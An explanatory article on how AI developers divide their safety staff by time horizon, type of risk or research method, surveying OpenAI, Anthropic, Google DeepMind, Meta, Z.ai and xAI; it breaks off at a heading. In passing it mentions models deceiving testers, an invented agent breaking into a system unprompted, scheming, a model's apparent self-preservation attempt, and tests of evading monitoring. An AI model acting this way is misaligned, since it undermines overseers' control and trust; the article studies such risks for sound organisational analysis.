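# Organizing AI safety teams by time horizon, by type of risk or by research method

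## What do safety teams at AI developers do, and how can their work be divided?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of them employs researchers and engineers to keep its models from causing serious harm. A dozen people can share all of this work, but a larger staff needs to be divided into teams. That division determines which specialists work together, who controls each budget and who is responsible for a failure.

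### The jobs

Much of the work happens while a model is still being trained. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes teaching models to follow core safety values, handle conflicting instructions from different sources, stay reliable under uncertainty and withstand inputs designed to fool them. This work is usually called alignment, which OpenAI defines elsewhere as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight".

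Other staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example in biology or hacking, either on its own or when misused. They often begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. OpenAI runs these evaluations throughout training and deployment. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made one team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risks, and had it report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. That document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that sets out the protections required at each level of model capability.

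Safeguards are measures around a deployed model that prevent or detect harmful use, such as account bans and classifiers, which are programs that flag or block dangerous requests. OpenAI combines safety training with monitoring after release, intelligence gathered from public sources, and information security, so that an incident would require every layer to fail at once. Aviation and nuclear power also use this approach.

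Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. If an evaluation shows that a model deceived its user in a test, for example, interpretability researchers try to find out what inside the model produced the deception and whether the model would also deceive users outside the test.

Safety teams also supervise agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running code or browsing the web. Staff monitor what agents do, confine them to secure environments and keep the means to shut them off. Research on scalable oversight supports this work by looking for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. One way is to have a second model write critiques, which in OpenAI's experience helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

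Finally, safety staff advise on model releases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject their safety recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The law now affects this work too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

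### The kinds of harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described a field that divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and they argued for a third category, structural risk. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, such as an automated phishing campaign. Accidents, as they used the word, are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, firms or AI systems, with no single culprit. They illustrated it with the European railways of 1914. The trains worked as their builders intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to bring about and widen the First World War.

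Misalignment means a model pursuing aims or taking actions its developer did not intend. The 2019 scheme would class it as an accident, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) It divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to how they can be addressed. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should greatly reduce them. To address misuse, the company tests whether a model has a harmful capability and, if it does, tightens security and limits deployment. Work on misalignment starts with good oversight of the model. Structural risks often each need their own approach. Google DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, though it expects some of the same technical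 work to help with structural risks. From here on, "accident" means only a mistake, which is harm caused by an error, with no ill will from the user and no unintended aim in the model.

Companies draw these boundaries in different places. OpenAI counts political censorship and surveillance as misuse, and its third category, "societal disruption", includes rising inequality and shifts in social norms. Misuse teams at two companies could therefore have rather different duties.

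The word "accident" is also disputed. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the poster's complaint to be that neither label fits negligence well, where nobody intended a catastrophe but somebody should have prevented it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks the word "structural" is the one that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. If Shah is right, structural risk is the hardest of the four to assign inside a company, because a manager who looks for the person or system at fault will not find one.

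A single event can also change category as investigators learn more. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A team responsible only for perception errors would have repaired a vision system that had worked.

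### Three ways to draw the lines

A developer can divide this work by time horizon, or how far in the future it expects the systems or harms to arrive. One team looks after the models customers use today, another prepares for the next generation, and perhaps a third studies systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had teams along these lines in 2023, according to McKay, in *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The argument for this design is that later problems differ in kind from earlier ones. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* argues that what works best on an earlier problem will probably fail on a later one, and that a solution to the later problem only sometimes solves the earlier one.

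Dividing safety work by type of risk gives each risk its own team. The categories can be as broad as misuse and misalignment or as narrow as biological weapons and hacking. Everyone on a team works to prevent the same harm, using whatever methods help.

When safety teams are divided by method, each team specializes in a research technique, such as interpretability, evaluations or scalable oversight. Its members apply that technique to any current or future risk for which it is useful.

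Two invented cases show how much the choice matters. In one, a user tricks a chatbot into helping write malware. In the other, an agent working on a routine task breaks into a computer system that nobody asked it to access.

| Case | By time horizon | By type of risk | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into helping with malware | Team for current models | Misuse team | Shared: model training (to make the model refuse) and classifiers (to block the request) |
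| An agent breaks into a system unprompted | Team for current models, though the researchers who study such behaviour may sit in the team for future models | Misalignment team | Shared: agent monitoring (to catch it), interpretability (to explain it) and model training (to correct it) |

If teams are divided by time horizon, the same people handle both cases because both models are already in use, even though only one failure began with a hostile user. Division by risk is meant to give each case one clear owner, but the owner depends on the cause, which nobody may know on the first day. A break-in looks much the same from outside whether a user secretly requested it, the agent misread its instructions or the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. Both cases also need people who understand hacking, and a company with few of them has to decide which team gets them. Division by method avoids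 disputes over which risk category a case belongs to, but then no single team is responsible for either case.

### The trade-off in organization theory

Factories, hospitals and ministries faced this choice long before AI companies did. In *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), a survey of the research, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg writes that placing people in one unit gives them a shared manager, budget and measure of performance and encourages them to talk informally, but tends to cut them off from everyone else. He cites a study of the West German transport ministry in which gaps in information were four times as likely in dealings between divisions as within them, and conflicts over the substance of policy were more than twice as frequent.

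He reduces the many possible bases for grouping to two. Functional grouping brings together people with the same skill or work process. Market grouping brings together everyone needed to serve a particular product, client or place. Of two Oregon wildlife agencies, the Fish Commission grouped by function, with separate units for research, fish culture, engineering and administration, while the Game Commission grouped by market, with five regional units that each did everything. Hatchery staff at the Fish Commission were more likely than those at the Game Commission to ignore biologists' recommendations.

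In these terms a method-based safety team is a functional group. A team for one type of risk is a market group, with a harm to prevent in the place of a customer to serve. Time horizon is closest to market grouping as well, if one thinks of each generation of models as a product line. (Mintzberg does discuss grouping by time, but he means shifts in a factory.)

The economist Herbert Simon objected that such labels are ambiguous, because every activity is a means to something above it and an end for something below it. A typist moves her fingers in order to type, and types in order to answer a letter. Interpretability can likewise be a means of catching misaligned models, and it is also a goal that researchers pursue for years. Mintzberg's answer is to judge means and ends from the viewpoint of the whole organization, for which preventing harm is the end and interpretability is a means.

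Each kind of grouping has documented drawbacks. Of the studies Mintzberg cites, the one closest to AI research covered 38 firms with US government research and development contracts. Firms that used project teams, a form of market grouping, were more likely to meet their cost and time targets, while managers and clients both rated firms with a strong functional base higher for technical excellence. When an advertising agency moved its specialists into client teams, they talked less with others in their own craft and disliked having generalists judge their work, and many left within a year. Functional grouping has the opposite weakness, because nobody is responsible for the overall result. When sales fall, marketing and manufacturing blame each other. The staff who train a model and the staff who build its classifiers might do the same if the model produced malware. These are old studies of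 other industries, and a correlation across 38 firms does not prove that structure caused the difference, but the findings are consistent on the direction of the trade-off.

According to *Content and process*, a 2023 article on conflict and decision-making in organizations, separate units let managers attend to a few subgoals at a time, which is useful when most of the dependencies between tasks stay inside a unit. A designer therefore needs to know which tasks depend on each other most. Mintzberg borrows a rule from the sociologist James Thompson, which is to group people who pass work back and forth first, then people who hand it on in sequence, and finally people who only share resources. By that rule, specialists who attack a model's defences and engineers who repair them belong in one team because each group's work changes what the other does next, and this favours division by risk.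 But an interpretability researcher at an early stage may exchange far more with other interpretability researchers than with anyone who works on a particular harm, which favours division by method.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch belonged to the school that holds no single organizational structure is best. Their 1967 article, which the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes, compared six industrial organizations through questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. The firms' sales, production and research units worked in different environments and came to differ in their goals, their habits and how far ahead they looked. Lawrence and Lorsch called this differentiation, and they called the work of joining the units' efforts integration. The most economically successful firms had a high degree of both. *Hospital Organizational Structure and Information Processing* (2023), which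 applies the same theory to hospitals, reports that such firms also seemed best equipped to adapt to change. Six firms are a small sample, but the finding suggests that even a well-designed structure needs coordination. A safety department that lets its specialists develop different goals and habits has to devote time and authority to combining their work.

### An illustration with 40 researchers

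Suppose a developer has 40 safety researchers, with ten specialising in each of four methods (model training, evaluations, interpretability and agent monitoring). They work on four risks (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risk).

If the company forms a team of ten for each risk, every team gets two or three specialists in each method. The misalignment team can plan and finish a project without asking anyone's permission. But its interpretability researchers have only one or two close colleagues, instead of the nine they would have on a single interpretability team, and one departure could halve the group. If two risk teams need a tool for reading a model's internals, each may build its own.

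If the company instead forms a team of ten for each method, specialists work alongside their peers and can take on larger technical projects. But addressing any one risk then requires all four teams to cooperate. Someone who wants a complete defence against misuse has to persuade four managers who each have other plans, and nobody below the head of safety has authority over the whole problem.

Dividing the staff by time horizon spreads them more thinly. Each of three teams would have 13 or 14 members, too few to assign a different person to each of the 16 combinations of four risks and four methods. A team would have to drop some combinations, or assume that certain risks exist only in the present and others only in the future.

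The comparison depends on the number of researchers. With 400, each risk team would have about 25 specialists in every method, so isolation would matter much less. Coordination between method-based teams would not become easier in the same way, and might well become harder.

Companies can reduce the drawbacks of choosing one way to divide the work. They can divide by one principle at the top and by another within each team, set up temporary task forces, or appoint a manager who is responsible for a risk across several teams but has no direct authority over their staff. They can also adopt a matrix, in which a researcher reports to both the head of a method and the head of a risk. Mintzberg notes that a matrix builds the conflict between the two aims into everyday work and that people find having two bosses stressful.

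Companies mix these principles. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an Interpretability team, which is organized around a research method, alongside a Frontier Red Team, which studies the implications of new models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. When OpenAI set up its Preparedness team for frontier risks, it told the team to coordinate with Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research.

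## How are safety teams divided at the leading developers today?

Much of the public evidence comes from one survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year and sends them a questionnaire beforehand. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies, five of which returned the questionnaire: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Earlier answers, from July and December 2025, make it possible to see what changed over a year.

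In one question, the institute asks companies for the name, mission and number of full-time technical staff of each team that works mainly on technical safety research. It also asks them to separate "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research". Its examples of product safety include safety classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Its examples of forward-looking research are mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a model, and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault.

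The institute asked for a division by time horizon, but only two companies sorted their teams that way, xAI (founded by Elon Musk) in July 2025 and Z.ai in July 2026. The institute's question also includes examples of safety topics, most of which are methods, such as scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluations. Companies may have borrowed these terms for their answers, so a list full of methods is only weak evidence that a company divides its staff by method.

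### OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute only that it had several teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. Its answer in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment, with seven "subteams and projects" between them. By July 2026 the list had an eighth entry, Preparedness. That team dates from 2023, so its absence in December probably reflects how OpenAI filled in the form.

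Six of the eight entries are methods. Mechanistic interpretability and chain-of-thought interpretability are ways of explaining a model's behaviour; the latter studies the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations are tests. "Automating Alignment" presumably means having AI models do alignment research. In "Safety oversight & control", control usually means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. Three of these six names appear word for word in the institute's question. OpenAI did not say which of the eight entries are teams, with a manager and a budget, and which are projects.

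The remaining two entries are closer to types of risk. "Faithfulness & anti-scheming" concerns misalignment. A model schemes when it hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, and its written reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. Preparedness covers catastrophic risks. In 2023 it belonged to a division by time horizon, but by August 2026 OpenAI was describing this work by subject, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) attributes that description to a spokesperson, who denied a report that the company had disbanded the team.

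Court testimony gives a different picture. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with oversight of safety across the company. He testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hayden Field covered his testimony for The Verge in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Besides giving the number in that title, Kolter listed the groups these people belong to:

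- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which applies the company's safety framework
- Alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- Model Policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

He also said that other teams now do some of the research of two teams that OpenAI had dissolved, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

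Kolter's list of OpenAI's safety groups mixes several ways of dividing the work, whereas the survey alone would suggest that the company divides it by method. Safety Systems began as the team for current models, Preparedness and Alignment each deal with a type of risk, and Model Policy and the investigators are defined by their jobs rather than by a risk or time horizon. These last two come closest to method-based teams, though neither practises a research technique. The two lists are compatible, since the institute asked only about technical research and Kolter was describing the whole safety staff. Division by method seems to be more common at the lower levels of the organization than at the top.

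In the earlier illustration with 40 researchers, each of the four risk teams had two or three specialists in every method. With 200 researchers, each team would have about 12. The real number would be lower because some of OpenAI's 200 people write policy or investigate incidents, but OpenAI could probably still group its researchers by risk without leaving many of them isolated.

### Anthropic

In December 2025 and again in July 2026, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its safety teams were alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, safeguards "and more". It gave no headcounts and did not separate product safety from longer-term research.

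Interpretability is a method-based team. Alignment Science works on misalignment and Safeguards mainly on misuse, so both are organized by type of risk. The Frontier Red Team is harder to classify because it applies a method, red-teaming (attacking or stress-testing a system to find out what it can be made to do), to a short list of dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons. Safeguards would handle a user who tricks Claude, Anthropic's model, into helping with malware. Alignment Science would probably handle an agent that breaks into a computer system unprompted, and interpretability researchers could help with either problem.

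In its December answer, Anthropic also mentioned two parts of Safeguards, a research team and a group that builds safeguards for Claude. This looks like a small division by time horizon inside a team for one type of risk, although the researchers may well study current models too.

In March 2026 Anthropic announced that the Frontier Red Team would join a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. The unit's other two founding teams are Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the unit as Head of Public Benefit. The unit's task is to tell the outside world what Anthropic learns from building frontier models and to work with others on the risks. Its staff includes machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and it has begun work on forecasting AI progress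 and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, has joined to lead a study of how AI could change the nature of economic activity.

The Institute's teams share an audience rather than a time horizon, a type of risk or a research method. Its red team and its economists use different methods and study different risks, in both present and future systems, but governments and the public can use the findings of both. In Mintzberg's terms, the Institute is a market group whose clients are mostly outside the company.

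Of the units these developers describe, the Institute comes closest to a team for structural risk. Its subjects include widespread job losses and strain on the courts, which would both fit that category. However, its stated task is to study and report on such problems, and Anthropic's announcement did not give it authority over how the company trains or releases models. One of its recruits, Zoë Hitzig, is responsible for connecting the economics research to model training, so the company evidently saw that someone would need to maintain that link.

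The move may also have a drawback. By Thompson's rule, the people who attack a model belong with those who repair its defences, but Anthropic has put its Frontier Red Team in a unit with economists and not with Safeguards. Anthropic still listed the red team among its safety research teams in July, and the red team may still work with Safeguards every day, but the two now have to coordinate across units.

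### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire in December 2025 and July 2026 but left the question about teams blank both times. Two of its researchers have since published an account of their own part of the company. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the main group there that works directly on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. (Shah is the researcher who defended the word "accident" in the forum debate described earlier.) The group as a whole therefore exists to address a type of risk, but its internal divisions mostly follow methods:

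- Agent control and monitorability covers monitoring of what agents do, and research on keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to check.
- Language model interpretability has its own team lead, Neel Nanda.
- Amplified oversight is the company's term for scalable oversight. Most of this work tests forms of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot the flaw in a bad argument.
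- Alignment evaluations include honeypots, which are situations taken from real use that give a model a chance to commit sabotage.
- Causal alignment is largely theoretical and concerns what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.
- Deep alignment studies how training shapes the behaviour of Gemini, Google's main family of models.
- Frontier safety assesses severe risks from new models and supports the company's internal decisions about them.

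Frontier safety is the only area defined by a type of risk. Deep alignment is defined by method in a broad sense, since its researchers work on model training, but its history has more to do with time horizon. The team used to look for approaches that might work on superhuman AI. It avoided the safety problems of current Gemini models because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models resemble the systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so safety progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over to those systems. They add that early design choices may constrain later models, and that near-future versions of Gemini might do AI research themselves and would then need to be aligned. The researchers choose projects that they expect to generalize, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production.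 A group with "AGI" in its name is therefore doing work that would go to the team for current models if teams were divided by time horizon.

The interpretability team has also moved towards immediate uses. Two years earlier it concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity down into separate concepts, but it shifted most of its effort elsewhere after mostly disappointing results on practical tasks. Its members helped to develop probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and Google now uses probes in production to counter misuse. They also investigate suspicious behaviour. In one case they traced a model's apparent attempt to preserve itself to ambiguous instructions, which made it closer to an accident than to misalignment. The team had by then worked on three of the four types of risk, which would have been difficult for a team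 restricted to one.

In 2024, much of Google's frontier safety work took place within the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, but according to Shah and Farquhar it now involves many teams across the company. For the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, their own team supplied the tests of stealth and situational awareness, and partner teams developed those for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. The stealth tests measure whether a model could evade monitoring, and the situational awareness tests measure how well it understands its own circumstances. Google's security staff also help build monitors for the agents that the company uses internally. The company's safety framework sets out what all these groups must assess, so they have a common plan even though they have different managers.

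### Meta, Z.ai and xAI

Meta did not complete the December 2025 survey. In July 2026 it named two teams to the Future of Life Institute, an AI Security Team and the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team". (MSL stands for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division.) The longer name combines preparation for catastrophic risks, a method (red teaming) and work on misalignment. If this is a single team, it can keep working on a failure whether the cause turns out to be misuse or misalignment. But Meta gave no missions or headcounts, and the name could describe a dozen generalists or three large groups under one head. The AI Security Team's name suggests that it protects against attackers, so it would be organized by type of risk.

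Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has given a different answer each time. In July 2025 it treated the matter as confidential. In December it named an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team, with a total of 20 to 30 technical staff, but preferred not to describe their missions. (Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model responds to users.) In July 2026 it named only a Safety Center, with "10+" staff who work on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Z.ai cut its staff, because "10+" is only a minimum and the December total may have included post-training staff who spend much of their time on other work.

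By its own description, the Safety Center is a near-term team, and Z.ai listed no longer-term counterpart. The company also reported in the July 2026 survey that it has an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, but that it has not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and much remains uncertain. It did not say who is responsible for the plan.

xAI was the only other company to use the Future of Life Institute's distinction. Its July 2025 answer to the institute listed four people. Three were "AI Safety Engineer" staff, who worked on both forward-looking research and improvements to current models, such as jailbreak prevention. The fourth worked on "Product Safety", which also meant jailbreak prevention. The division hardly existed in practice, because three of the four worked on both sides of it.

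In December 2025 xAI returned the survey but left the question about teams blank. It also reported having no plan for keeping AGI controllable, though in July it had said it was working on one. It did not return the 2026 survey. By then SpaceX had acquired it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported in April. The institute's July 2026 summary found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. Since xAI had not answered, that finding does not rule out a team unknown to outsiders, but a safety staff of four a year earlier makes a large one seem unlikely.

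### The six compared

The table assigns each named team to the principle that fits it best. Some assignments rest on little more than the team's name.

| Developer | By time horizon | By type of risk | By method | Safety staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems (originally for current models) | Preparedness; Alignment; faithfulness and anti-scheming | Mechanistic and chain-of-thought interpretability; automating alignment; oversight and control; dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations; more loosely, Model Policy and investigations | About 200 (2026) |
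| Anthropic | None named | Alignment Science (misalignment); Safeguards (misuse); Societal Impacts and Economic Research (structural risk) | Interpretability; Frontier Red Team | None |
| Google DeepMind | None named | AGI Safety and Alignment Team as a whole; frontier safety | Interpretability; amplified oversight; agent control and monitorability; alignment evaluations; causal alignment; deep alignment | None |
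| Meta | None named | Preparedness and alignment (parts of a combined team); AI Security | Red teaming (part of the same combined team) | None |
| Z.ai | Safety Center (immediate product safety) | None named | None named | 10 or more (July 2026) |
| xAI | Product Safety; AI Safety Engineer (both horizons) | None named | None named | 4 (July 2025) |

The three developers that describe their safety teams in the most detail all divide them partly by risk and partly by method. Google DeepMind does this most tidily, using one principle to define the group as a whole and the other to define most of its parts. OpenAI and Anthropic have teams of both kinds side by side, so some boundaries separate two risks and others separate a risk from a method. Disputes over who owns a project are probably more likely between a team defined by risk and one defined by method. For example, Anthropic's Alignment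 Science and Interpretability teams would each have a good claim to study a model that deceived its testers.

Division by time horizon remains mainly at Z.ai and in xAI's old answer, the two cases with the fewest staff. Their size may explain this, because a company with ten safety staff has to look after its current product first and has few specialists to organize in any other way. The form may also have contributed, since these two companies followed the institute's instructions most closely.

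No developer named a team for accidents, but ordinary product engineers may handle those, and the institute had asked only about safety research. Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese company in the index, divides its safety work by which part of the system needs protecting, a principle the table has no column for. The team that builds its Qwen models handles one layer, and its parent company's security team handles the other.

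The headcounts can't be used to rank the developers. Kolter's figure of 200 covers everyone who works on safety at OpenAI, including people who write policy, while the institute asked only for technical research staff. Z.ai gave a minimum, and xAI's figure is well over a year old. A team's size would be better evidence of a company's priorities than the team's name, but Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute no figures. It is therefore impossible to tell, for example, whether interpretability at Anthropic has five times as many people as Safeguards or a fifth as many.

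The answers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's entry in the July 2026 index still named Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems. That same month he told colleagues he was leaving and the company put its safety teams under Glaese, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were still in a "messy reorganization". A company's answer can also stay the same when its structure changes, as when Anthropic listed the same four groups before and after it moved the Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute.

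## What happens when teams are divided by time horizon?

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety staff by time horizon on a larger scale than Z.ai or xAI later did. It disbanded its team for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, after ten months. It has since disbanded two later groups that focused on AGI, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

### OpenAI's three teams

OpenAI's Safety Systems team worked on the risks of current tools, and its Superalignment team worked on future systems that would be more capable than people. Preparedness had a timeframe between the two, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and evaluated the most powerful models as OpenAI developed and introduced them. In December 2023 it had four members, including its head, Aleksander Madry, who expected it to grow to 15 or 20, about the size of each of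 the other teams.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains the most distant of the three. The company aligned its models with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI expected that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so it concluded that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed breakthroughs. A footnote adds that other assumptions could fail too, including that a model cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

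The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. To trust such a system, the researchers would need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge. They would also need automated searches for bad behaviour and its internal causes, and they would deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade but was very unsure of the pace. It chose superintelligence over AGI as its target because that was the harder problem.

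Preparedness had a more practical purpose. OpenAI launched the team with a post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, about the dangers of misusing future models more advanced than any then in existence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the team's forecasts were meant to give the company time to prepare protections, and OpenAI would release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower with those protections in place. Preparedness measured the risks but relied on other teams, including the two on either side of it in time horizon, to recommend protections.

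### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. (Compute is the use of the specialized chips that train and run AI models.) Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total until then (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

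The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. It also had no schedule. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team's first-year share could therefore have been anywhere from 1% to 20% of the July 2023 supply.

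All six of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

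These sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team therefore very likely got much less than it expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its word. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the company was not yet late when it closed the team. It had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not just for the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. There would have been less room for dispute if OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount each quarter to a named recipient.

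### The end of Superalignment

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them thought the compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. If that person is right, the team was short of compute even when it had a co-founder's support.

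When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on making later models safe.

Four days after Leike resigned, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update. The company said that it had to succeed at safety "across multiple time horizons" and that this work had always taken place throughout OpenAI, but the update named no team responsible for the long-term goal. It listed ten safety practices. The one on alignment research covers factual errors, harmful content and jailbreaks, and none of the ten is research on how to supervise systems smarter than people.

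More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that by his estimate about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and "AGI safety" has no clear boundary. But Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, and if all ten were among the 30, they would account for most of the drop. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but gave no other figure in the statement she quotes. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated walkout, and said some of those who stayed could continue similar projects on other teams.

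### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. In October 2024, he announced his resignation and said OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members to other teams. Its economists went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

The team's focus on the distant future resulted partly from earlier reorganizations. Brundage had once worked on safety testing and current questions of AI governance. Meyer (2024) recounts in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI hired experienced policy staff who took over some of the near-term work, until his job was only about a possible superhuman AGI. Meyer notes that early employees at fast-growing technology companies often lose duties in this way. But the change also meant that fewer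 colleagues needed Brundage's work week to week.

In its explanation, OpenAI discussed Brundage but not his team. A spokesperson said independent research would give him "an impact on a wider scale", and the company offered him funding and early access to models. Brundage's own reasons included limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

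Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its head. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganization, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. The company described the team as "a support function" that had helped employees and the public understand the mission, and said its members would do similar work elsewhere.

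If that description is accurate, Mission Alignment did little long-term safety research, so it is weak evidence about such work. Achiam does look far ahead in his new job, studying how the world will change in response to AGI and what follows it, but he no longer has a team.

All three teams ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. But when the head of Safety Systems left in July 2026, OpenAI put the safety teams under another executive. Preparedness may be an exception among the teams that looked beyond current models, because OpenAI denies disbanding it.

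### The case for a separate long-term team

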